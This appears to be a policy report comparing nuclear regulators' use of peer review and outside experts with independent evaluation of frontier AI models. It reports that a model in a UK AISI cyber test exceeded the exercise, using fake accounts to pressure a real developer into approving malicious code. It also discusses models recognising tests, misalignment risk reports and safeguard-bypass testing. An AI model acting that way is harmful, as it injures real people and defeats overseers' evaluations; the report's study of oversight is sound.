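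Members review each other every three years. Each government writes a national report on how it meets its obligations and circulates it months before the review meeting. The other members send written questions about the report, which the government answers. At the meeting the members divide into groups, and each country presents its report to its group and takes further questions. The group agrees on the country's main challenges, and a rapporteur reports them to the full meeting. The debates are confidential, but the members publish a summary and many governments publish their reports.

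Countries without nuclear plants can join too. Ireland has no power reactors, but as a member it can question France or the United Kingdom about theirs and expect an answer. This gives weak states a regular opportunity to question strong ones, which neither IAEA review does. No treaty gives governments that depend on foreign AI models a similar opportunity.

However, the quality of the questions depends on the people who write them. The reviewers work mainly from the government's own report and don't inspect its plants or its regulator. The treaty also has no penalty for a poor report. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen the safety obligations for new and existing plants. The members couldn't agree on it, and in 2015 they adopted a declaration of principles that isn't legally binding.

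### The case for and against voluntary review

The main argument for voluntary review is that it encourages candour. A regulator that wants help has good reason to show reviewers its weak inspection programme, but would have reason to hide it if it feared a public score or a ban on its country's airlines. The self-assessment also makes officials look for problems before the reviewers arrive. Some officials may welcome a foreign recommendation for more staff because they can show it to a finance minister who has ignored their own requests.

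Reviewers learn from the missions as well. The IAEA recruits them from national authorities, and they return with ideas from the host country. This gives strong regulators a reason to lend their staff. An inspector from a small country can also help review a much larger country's regulator, if they have enough experience.

Participation has been wide for a voluntary scheme. The agency even submitted its own internal radiation safety rules to a regulatory review in autumn 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). A government may find it easier to invite a foreign team when powerful countries have done the same, since the invitation then doesn't suggest that anything is wrong.

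The first objection is that the host has so much control. It decides whether and when to invite a team, and whether to publish the report. It can exclude some facilities or agencies from a regulatory review if it gives a reason. It can ignore recommendations it dislikes and not ask for a follow-up. A government with an incompetent or corrupt regulator may never invite a team.

This self-selection makes the record look better than it is, because the 85% closure rate leaves out countries that did nothing and did not invite reviewers back. Countries with old nuclear programmes have also shown little interest in the infrastructure review. By 2020, South Africa was the only country expanding an existing programme that had requested one, although the agency considers the review useful for others whose laws and skills have become outdated.

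A group of states can make such reviews compulsory for its members. The European Union requires each of its countries to host a regulatory review every ten years, along with a separate one on radioactive waste. Mikulas Turner of the Slovak regulator described the double obligation as a challenge. Even when a review is compulsory, the reviewers can't force a government to act on what they find.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

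Japan is a demanding test of voluntary review because it had far more nuclear expertise than any country new to nuclear power. In June 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident, an IAEA team spent six days reviewing Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power through its energy agency. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's licensing work and issued safety guides.

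The reviewers accepted that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency, and suggested that the law could make this clearer. They recommended that Japan clarify NISA's role in relation to the commission, especially in producing safety guides. They noted that Japanese law didn't require reactor designers to consider severe accidents, which go beyond what a plant is designed to withstand. Japanese officials thought existing precautions made such accidents sufficiently unlikely. The reviewers advised NISA to develop a more systematic approach to severe accidents.

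Japan did not move NISA out of the ministry or resolve the overlap between the two bodies, and it had not hosted a follow-up mission by the time of the accident. Japan also belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires members to separate regulation from promotion. It had reported to the other members at their review meetings, but this did not lead it to move NISA either.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled most of its emergency power, and three reactors melted down. The IAEA Director General's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, found that several organisations shared responsibility for nuclear safety in Japan, and that it wasn't fully clear which could issue binding instructions without delay. It criticised a rigid inspection programme that made it harder for the regulator to identify new problems. It also found that Japanese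 rules had fallen behind international practice on severe accidents, safety culture and the regular reassessment of plants and natural hazards.

The 2007 team had noticed two of the weaknesses that the agency later described, the unclear division of roles and the lack of rules on severe accidents, but it had been too generous about a third. In 2012 the Japanese parliament's investigation commission concluded that the nuclear industry had captured its regulators. A team that spends six days with a regulator's documents and senior staff would struggle to detect this, particularly when the host has chosen to invite it and hopes for a good report.

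Acting on the recommendations might not have prevented the accident. A clearer division of work between NISA and the commission would not by itself have protected the plant's generators from the tsunami. Stricter rules on severe accidents might have led the operator to install backup power on higher ground, but only if the regulator had been willing to make it spend the money.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission outside the industry ministry. The authority invited a regulatory review in January 2016, and the reviewers urged Japan to make its inspections simpler and more flexible. Parliament changed the law in 2017, and a new inspection system began in April 2020. The IAEA had no more power over Japan than it had in 2007, but this time the regulator wanted the changes and the government was prepared to make them.

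## How new nuclear regulators use outside experts

Japan had decades of experience with reactors when it replaced its regulator, but a country buying its first reactor has to license a design that only the vendor, the vendor's home regulator and a few specialist organisations fully understand. The preliminary safety analysis report for the first two reactors in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) ran to 9,000 pages, according to *FANR Licencing/Inspection of the Construction of a Nuclear Facility in the UAE* (Viktorsson, 2012). Viktorsson was then deputy head of the country's nuclear regulator, which had to judge the report before construction could begin.

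In 2021 the IAEA published accounts by experts from the nuclear regulators of Bangladesh, Belarus, Pakistan, Turkey and the UAE. All five regulators used outside experts. Pakistan had run a reactor since 1971, but the other four countries were new to nuclear power. The IAEA did not check the accounts against its safety standards. Regulators have reason to describe their own work favorably, so their admissions of weakness are more credible than their claims of success.

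### The informed customer

*Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body*, a 2013 IAEA guide, uses the term "intelligent customer" for a regulator that knows enough to specify the work it buys, question it and decide for itself what to do with the result. The IAEA advises regulators to keep adequate competence of their own in every core function, such as safety assessment and inspection. A regulator that outsources a whole function soon loses the ability to judge whether it is being done well.

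Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a reactor would stay cool if the site lost all outside power. An informed customer can leave the computer simulation to a contractor, but its own staff should be able to say which accidents the contractor must simulate. They should also notice if the contractor assumed that power would return after eight hours when a storm could cut off the site for three days, and they have to decide whether the result is good enough for a licence.

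The contractor may be a technical support organization, a body outside the regulator that keeps specialists, data and computer models ready for this kind of analysis. Some countries have one that mainly serves the national regulator. In 2017 the IAEA's members were encouraged to consider setting up such organizations, according to the IAEA's *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (2018). Regulators can also turn to universities, engineering companies, retired inspectors or foreign regulators.

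Many outside experts have other clients. In its 2018 guide, *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, the IAEA warns about experts who take money from the nuclear industry, belong to a body that promotes nuclear technology, or advise a vendor on the same issue in another country. It also mentions conflicts of national interest. The IAEA says regulators should eliminate actual conflicts and manage potential ones, and should ask another adviser if they can't verify that the first is adequately protected against conflicts.

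In a small field, every available expert may have ties to the industry. In 2013 the IAEA advised regulators to supervise such experts closely and check their work for bias. Spotting bias in a technical report is hard for a new regulator, because it takes much of the expertise the regulator was trying to buy. A second opinion is more useful, because if two advisers disagree, even inexperienced staff know where to ask more questions.

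As in aviation, the regulator remains responsible for its decisions even when it hires outside experts. It should supervise contractors' dealings with the plant's owner, so that nobody mistakes a consultant's remark for an official demand, and record how it handled disagreements. In its safety guide for newcomers, the IAEA adds that the regulator's advisers should be independent of the operator's advisers. If experts disagree about an unlikely but catastrophic event, the regulator should make the cautious decision. This rule especially helps a weak regulator, which can follow it without working out which expert is right.

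### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE began recruiting for its regulator before the regulator legally existed. The organisation preparing the nuclear programme hired several experienced senior people, including the regulator's future head. A 2009 law then created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), before the government awarded the construction contract to a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation.

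In 2010 the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation, the plant's owner, applied to build the first two of four reactors at Barakah, west of Abu Dhabi. By then FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, had about 110 employees, a licensing procedure and the regulations it needed for this stage. It had hired experienced foreigners to lead much of the work, as other UAE employers often do.

FANR used a reference plant, a similar plant that the vendor's home regulator has already licensed, instead of assessing the whole design from scratch. For Barakah this was Shin-Kori 3 and 4 in South Korea. Under agreements with FANR, the Korean authorities provided their safety assessments, training places for FANR staff and help with inspecting suppliers. A new regulator has to arrange such agreements early, because a foreign safety review can contain trade secrets and export-controlled information, as the IAEA's *Guidelines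 for Documenting Leveraged Information* explains.

FANR then sorted the application by how much it could rely on the Korean review. It carried out its own review where:

- the Korean assessment did not show that the plant met UAE requirements;
- the UAE design differed from the one Korea had approved;
- the site had features unique to the UAE;
- operating experience since the Korean approval had raised new questions.

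The site was a major topic because no Korean assessment could establish that Barakah was suitable for a reactor. FANR also asked the IAEA to send a mission to evaluate the site. Other work covered radioactive waste storage, severe accident analysis and changes to suit the plant to local conditions.

FANR hired three technical support organizations from the United States and Europe to help with the review. It divided the safety report into packages on subjects such as siting, reactor design and radiation protection, and the contractors drafted their evaluations on a secure online system. FANR's experienced staff coordinated the work and made the decisions. American experts were a sensible choice because the Korean reactor was developed from an American design that the US regulator had certified.

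The Fukushima accident happened while FANR was reviewing the application. In July 2011 FANR told ENEC to work out what the accident meant for Barakah, using the specification European regulators had drawn up for their "stress tests". These tests assess how a plant would cope with extreme events such as floods and a total loss of power. ENEC reported in December and committed to changes, including waterproof doors, longer-lasting batteries and connections for pumping in water from outside.

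On 17 July 2012 FANR's board approved the construction licence with conditions, and ENEC still had to send more evidence that some of its technical solutions met the requirements. Viktorsson reported that FANR had completed the major licensing work according to a plan it set in January 2011, two months before the triple meltdown at Fukushima. That may reflect good planning, but FANR absorbed the lessons of the accident without moving its deadline, which raises the question of whether it gave the deadline priority.

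When a regulator relies on a reference plant, an error in the unchanged part of the design can escape both reviews, a risk familiar from the Boeing 737 MAX. The Korean plant was also still under construction when FANR reviewed the design, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and it did not start operating until January 2016. So in 2012 FANR could consult Korean analysis of the design but had no operating record for a reactor of this type.

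Inspections gave FANR its own evidence. By October 2012 its inspectors had visited the site 11 times that year, vendors three times, and ENEC twice to check its management. They recorded 46 findings, 19 of them at vendors, and judged most to have little effect on safety. The inspection teams combined FANR staff with consultants from its support organizations and observers or consultants from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, the South Korean regulator's technical body. Koreans therefore helped inspect Korean suppliers, but in teams that could include people from elsewhere.

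ENEC applied for an operating licence in 2015, and the builders finished the first unit in March 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE regulator in final leg of Barakah operating licence assessment*. FANR issued the licence in February 2020. The plant was originally due to enter commercial operation in 2017, but a delay was announced that year. NucNet's *UAE Regulator Conducting Rigorous and Stringent Reviews* (2020) lists the official reasons, which included time for international assessments and more preparation for the plant's operators. ENEC said the delay followed lessons from Shin-Kori 3. By then the reference plant was running and could supply the practical experience missing in 2012.

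FANR employed 220 people by 2019, and 67% of them were Emirati. It had given students scholarships to study abroad, supported graduate courses in Abu Dhabi and sent new recruits to Korea for training. As its staff grew in number and skill, it bought less work from the support organizations for each successive application. The 67% figure doesn't show how many of the specialists were Emirati, and about 70 employees were still foreign. Even so, the falling use of contractors suggests that FANR was learning from them.

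### Bangladesh

Bangladesh signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Russia in 2011 and later a contract for two Russian reactors at Rooppur. It created the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA) in 2012. BAERA licensed construction of the first reactor in 2017 and the second in 2018.

BAERA's main source of help was also Russia. It signed an agreement with Rostechnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator, and a contract with VO Safety, Rostechnadzor's technical support organization. The arrangements cover almost everything a regulator does. The Russian experts help to:

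- develop licensing requirements, regulations and inspection procedures;
- train the staff who will apply them;
- review the licensing documents;
- inspect the plant and its suppliers.

There are good reasons to hire experts from Rostechnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator. It knows Rooppur's type of reactor well, and the IAEA recommends consulting the vendor country's regulator. Rooppur's reference plant, Novovoronezh-2, had been operating since August 2016, so BAERA had better evidence of how the reactor performs in operation than FANR had in 2012.

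But Russian experts would also find it awkward to report a serious fault. The reactor is a Russian state export, and Rostechnadzor had already licensed the reference plant, so a fault in the design could reveal a mistake in its earlier review. An organisation that helps write the rules, train the inspectors and review the application could also miss the same fault at every stage. None of this shows that the advice was poor, but BAERA had fewer ways to find out whether it was.

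| | UAE | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator created | 2009 | 2012 |
| First construction licence | 2012 | 2017 |
| Regulator's staff | About 110 in 2010; 220 in 2019 | 85 in 2019, including 30 technical staff |
| Main outside help with reviews | Three organizations from the US and Europe; Korean authorities | Russian regulator and its technical body |
| Reference plant at first construction licence | Under construction | Operating |
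| Minister to whom the regulator reports | Presidential affairs | Science and technology |

In 2019, after licensing both units, BAERA had 30 technical staff, 35 support staff and 20 outsourced support workers. IRDP's guide for new regulators implies about 70 regulatory staff for two reactors. BAERA's people also had to oversee a research reactor, radioactive waste and hospitals. The authority planned to recruit more in three phases by 2025, but the plant's owner then expected to load fuel in 2022. (The first fuel did not reach the site until autumn 2023.)

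BAERA's own rules were also late. By the time of the IAEA's report, it had issued only two regulations, one on choosing a site and one on its employees' terms of service. It also relied on rules made under a 1993 law and on Russian codes and standards. After BAERA had issued the construction licences, VO Safety was still helping it develop a management system, including descriptions of its main regulatory procedures.

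BAERA's independence is open to question because it reports to the science and technology minister, who is also responsible for the organisation developing nuclear power. The minister appoints BAERA's chairman and members, and the ministry approves its regulations. BAERA replies that the law lets it make its own decisions without undue pressure. The IAEA report acknowledges that the arrangement looks like a potential conflict.

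IAEA teams reviewed Bangladesh's nuclear infrastructure in 2011 and returned in 2016, according to Yasuraoka's *International Trends of Nuclear Power and IAEA Milestones Approach* (2020). Bangladesh's regulator, BAERA, describes staff shortages similar to those IAEA teams have found in other countries new to nuclear power. The IAEA also keeps an unpublished profile of each newcomer, with a score out of three for each infrastructure issue.

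### A second opinion for Belarus

Belarus bought two Russian reactors, and Russia's nuclear regulator, Rostechnadzor, trained Belarusian inspectors on the job and advised them during complex inspections. Belarus's own regulator, Gosatomnadzor, started with 39 people in a department of the emergencies ministry. An IAEA infrastructure team found gaps in Gosatomnadzor's capacity in 2012, and the following year the government raised the number of posts to 82.

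Belarus designated 16 domestic organisations in 2012 to provide technical support to its nuclear regulator. Building their competence was harder, because they had to learn the work at the same time as the regulator. In 2017 the president created a new centre to coordinate them.

Belarus also obtained an opinion from outside Russia. It stress-tested the plant, and in 2018 a team of European regulators reviewed the results, visited the site and recommended further safety improvements. Lithuania, an EU member whose capital is about 50 km from the plant, strongly opposed the project. This gave the European side an interest in finding faults, while Russia wanted the export to go smoothly. A conclusion that both sides accept is therefore more convincing than one from either alone, although neither side's interest proves it was biased.

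The European reviewers examined how the plant would withstand extreme events, which is only part of what a regulator assesses before granting a licence. They also had no power over the schedule. Belarus connected the first reactor to the grid in November 2020, before the reviewers had finished checking how it had responded to their recommendations.

### When reliance becomes dependence

All three regulators relied on people who knew more than they did, including officials from the vendor's country. The UAE's regulator, FANR, was in a stronger position largely because it could compare advisers. If a Korean assessment looked too optimistic, FANR could ask an American or European specialist who had no part in the original approval. Bangladesh had some support from India's regulator and the IAEA, but its main contract for reviewing the plant was with a Russian organisation.

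How a country uses the time available matters more than how much it has. Bangladesh's regulator, BAERA, issued its first construction licence five years after it was created, while the UAE's, FANR, took three. But FANR had already hired more than 100 people when the application arrived, and BAERA was still short of staff two years after issuing its first licence. Outside experts can fill some gaps at short notice, but they can't give the regulator's own staff the experience to supervise them.

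Staff also have to stay long enough to use what they learn. BAERA's chairman and members serve fixed three-year terms, but the first unit was due to take about six years from construction licence to commissioning. Unless the government renews their terms, the members who approve construction will leave before they can assess the finished plant. Trained engineers may also leave for better pay at the power company. The IAEA advises regulators to offer competitive salaries and to pass on the knowledge of departing staff.

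Even good advice is of little use to a regulator that can't delay the project. Barakah's first unit earned nothing for almost two years between its completion and its operating licence, at a plant that cost $24.4 billion in total (Energy & Utilities, *Operating licence issued for first phase of UAE nuclear power project*, 2020). The delay shows that the government could tolerate an expensive wait, though not that FANR defied anyone, since ENEC itself wanted time to prepare its operators. In Bangladesh, if the regulator's chairman holds up the power station, he or she risks annoying the minister who decides on reappointment.

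### Can poorer countries afford it?

The UAE had the money to buy this kind of independence by paying experienced foreigners and three support organizations at the same time. The IAEA recognises that public service rules, language and culture, as well as pay levels, may prevent other regulators from hiring expatriates.

Turkey's case shows that a country can buy a Russian reactor without relying only on Russian advisers. Turkey bought the same type of reactor as Bangladesh, with the same reference plant, but it hired the Czech company ÚJV Řež to help assess the application for the first unit at Akkuyu and the German company TÜV SÜD to help with the second. Turkey was not a model in other respects, because it created a new independent regulator in July 2018, three months after the old one had licensed construction of the first unit, and then had to transfer staff and unfinished work.

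Pakistan is a stronger counterexample because it is much poorer than the UAE or Turkey. It bought Chinese reactors and used Chinese institutes to help review and inspect them, but it also contracted VUJE, a Slovak company. Its regulator had about 850 employees in 2017, including specialists in two support centres of its own. Pakistan had been building up this expertise since its first reactor opened in 1971, while the UAE bought part of its expertise in a few years. A poor newcomer has neither the UAE's money nor Pakistan's decades of experience.

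A government can make a nuclear project pay for its own safety review. Since 2014 the UAE has required nuclear licence holders to cover 90% of the approved budget of its regulator, FANR, and fees provide about a quarter of the Pakistani regulator's income. At the price of the UAE's Barakah plant, each $100 million spent on independent review would add about 0.4% to the cost of the plant. A government that can borrow billions for reactors can probably find that money, provided it doesn't rely on what is left in the regulator's annual budget. The IAEA warns that fees must not give the licence holder influence over the regulator, so the law should set the payment and let the regulator choose the reviewers.

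A country with less to spend could pay for a second opinion on only the few questions where an error would be most dangerous, such as emergency cooling, and rely on the vendor's regulator for more of the rest. It would still need people who can identify those questions. It should also settle the funding and its access to the vendor's data before signing the construction contract, because the vendor has more reason to agree while it could still lose the sale.

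## What expert evaluators can establish about frontier models

A government that wants a second opinion on an AI model has far fewer evaluators to choose from than one that wants a nuclear reactor checked. At the end of 2026, the main evaluators outside the developers are three government bodies and a few private groups. Several countries have spent decades learning to assess reactors, which is why Pakistan could hire a Slovak company to check a Chinese one.

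| Evaluator | Main subjects | Basis of its access |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, safeguards, behaviour | Agreements with developers |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Capabilities and security | Agreements with developers |
| AI Office, European Union | General-purpose models on the EU market | Law |
| METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley | Autonomous work, AI research, companies' risk reports | Agreements with developers |
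| Apollo Research, a company in London | Deception and scheming | Agreements with developers |

### Access by consent and access by law

AISI has hired staff from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories and evaluated more than 30 models, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. It has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. The CEPA article was written by a Google policy fellow who is enthusiastic about AISI but acknowledges that it can't impose decisions on companies or governments. AISI also can't insist on seeing a model, as Anthropic's earlier refusal showed.

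CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. Its job is to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Since June the US government has also run a classified benchmarking process, CEPA reports. Other governments can't read the results unless Washington shares them. Members of Congress have proposed several bills on frontier AI, but as of early December none had become law.

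American states have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to give any evaluator access. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Even these laws may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would have overridden much state law.

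The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies with the Act, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Office may demand access to the model, including its source code, and may appoint outside experts to test it. The Act's timetable allows the EU to enforce these rules from August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. American companies that sell in Europe have to comply. But the Act gives countries outside the EU, such as Kenya or Brazil, no right to see what the Office finds. A legal right to source code would also be of little use to a state without engineers who can work with it.

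Private groups depend entirely on developers to invite them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger from AI agents that they use internally. No outsider can write a comparable report on a developer that declines to take part.

Testing dangerous capabilities can do harm. In one AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it real internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes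 how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with these changes. A small state that opened a laboratory for such tests would need similar precautions and might have no equivalent agency to help.

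### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's models and safety claims several times in 2026, with very different access each time.

| Published | Subject | What METR had | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | To review and edit the summary |
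| October | Risk from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal risk report | To veto or redact (it did neither) |
| November | How fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks at the company, about 15 interviews and internal data | To redact non-public information |

The October review concerns the kind of claim a health ministry might most want to rely on. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company assessed the models it had on 15 July, including one it had not released. One part deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, in settings where this could be catastrophic. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. Its argument has several layers:

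- The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed.
- The misalignment Anthropic already knows about should cause little harm.
- Severe misalignment that shows up across many situations, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did misbehave, monitoring and security measures would probably limit the damage.

In the last layer, Anthropic considers its measures likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models being unable to do great harm, or on Anthropic being right that it hasn't missed such misalignment.

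*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of that section. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight because they used only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training.

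Jurkovic and colleagues were much less satisfied with the methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's approach would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is very weak evidence if the assessment would have produced it even when the risk was high. METR and Anthropic reached the same conclusion, but a government that heard only the conclusion would not know how little of Anthropic's reasoning METR had endorsed.

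The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an official who had studied the published report carefully would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring. More expertise wouldn't have helped, because the relevant examples weren't in the report.

METR agreed mainly because of the limits of the models' capabilities, which are also hard to establish by testing. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the model did too well for METR to find one. It solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had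 seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results fitted the general trend. This expert judgement is reasonable, but it also drew on information from Anthropic and has to be made again for every stronger model.

Outside reviewers can nevertheless show that a developer has claimed too much. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR then reviewed a revised version and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public report.

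### Working inside the company

In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It wants evaluators to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but no law obliged it to open its offices to METR.

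Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions but can still require them to remove certain sensitive information.

METR published its first results on 5 November. Its staff had put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times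 the old rate. Such a wide range after eleven weeks with internal data suggests that some questions are hard even for experts with excellent access.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Whether they had crossed it depended on a technical judgement, so an ordinary auditor with a copy of the policy couldn't have settled the question.

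METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers outside the company can't follow all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss, which is far better than silent editing, but a foreign government still has to take the conclusions largely on trust. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reader might have reached a different view.

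### Models that recognise a test

Access to documents doesn't solve the problem of evaluation awareness, which can make a model's good behaviour in a staged test misleading.

In December AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This leaves evaluators with very few runs in which the model didn't consider this possibility to compare with the rest. The finding doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better, because a model can consider that it might be in an evaluation and then do what it would have done anyway.

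If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the usual upper limit on the misbehaviour rate after a clean record, roughly 3/*n*. Suppose an evaluator carries out 1,000 runs, and the model suspects it is being tested in all but 40. Even if it behaves perfectly in those 40, its true rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as about 7%.

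Developers often make claims about much rarer events. To support a rate below 0.01%, the evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs in which the model voices no suspicion, out of about 750,000 runs in total. This assumes that the model always voices its suspicions, and that the few runs in which it voices none resemble normal use. Records of actual use avoid some of these difficulties, but the developer holds those records.

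In March, METR (2026) cautioned that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

The AISI incident led to a disagreement of this kind. AISI and Anthropic both investigated and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation. Only improved training would make a newer model safer for a ministry to use. If the company that trained the models and the institute that tested them can't agree on the explanation, another government is unlikely to be able to tell which is right.

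### Where expert verification is weakest

The experts' record differs greatly between the kinds of claim that developers make.

| Claim | What experts can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | That the claim is false, if the model succeeds in a test | That the claim is true, especially once the model has solved the hardest tests |
| The model behaves well | That it misbehaves in particular situations | How it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
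| The safeguards hold | That attackers can get round them, and whether a repair works | That no other way round exists |
| The company follows its procedures | Whether records and staff accounts agree with the claim | Matters the company doesn't let evaluators see, or that require a disputed technical judgement |

Claims about behaviour are the hardest to verify, because more resources don't guarantee an evaluator a better answer. More time and more skilled attackers at least make tests of capability or safeguards more demanding. Verifying procedural claims depends more on access than on new science, so the employee-like arrangement at Anthropic should help most with these claims.

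AISI's dozen or more discoveries in GPT-5 show that expert testing can make a model safer without proving that it is safe. A government should value that work, but it shouldn't assume that AISI found a model safe just because AISI tested it.

### What the Network does

Ten government bodies try to make such tests more consistent through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and later renamed it. The UK coordinates it in 2026.

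The Network develops methods and has no power to inspect a developer. Its members also have their own aims. NIST says that American participation should promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government outside the Network can still use its methods, but takes no part in deciding what the members work on.

The most useful example for states without AI expertise is a joint exercise to find out whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages, and how to test this more reliably. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

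Participants in one exercise tested two models with downloadable weights in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili, Farsi, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Both an AI model and human reviewers graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI grader's reliability also varied. The participants concluded that testers need culturally appropriate translations and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

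Kenya's part in this exercise shows that a country doesn't need a frontier laboratory to contribute. A Kiswahili speaker can tell a dangerous answer from a clumsy translation, which a security specialist in London may be unable to do. The participants also didn't need a developer's permission, because the models' weights were downloadable. But the results concern only two models, and a company that keeps its weights private could refuse to join a similar exercise.

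The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice*. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the tested model's answers. New evaluators are likely to start with these because they are cheap to repeat.

Suppose a new institute wants to know whether a model can answer advanced chemistry questions. Under the guidance it would:

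1. define the ability it wants to measure and the purpose of the test;
2. look for an existing set of questions that measures this ability, and check whether leading models already score so highly that it no longer separates them;
3. consider whether the model may have seen the questions in training;
4. try different instructions and settings to bring out the model's best performance;
5. compare a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements.

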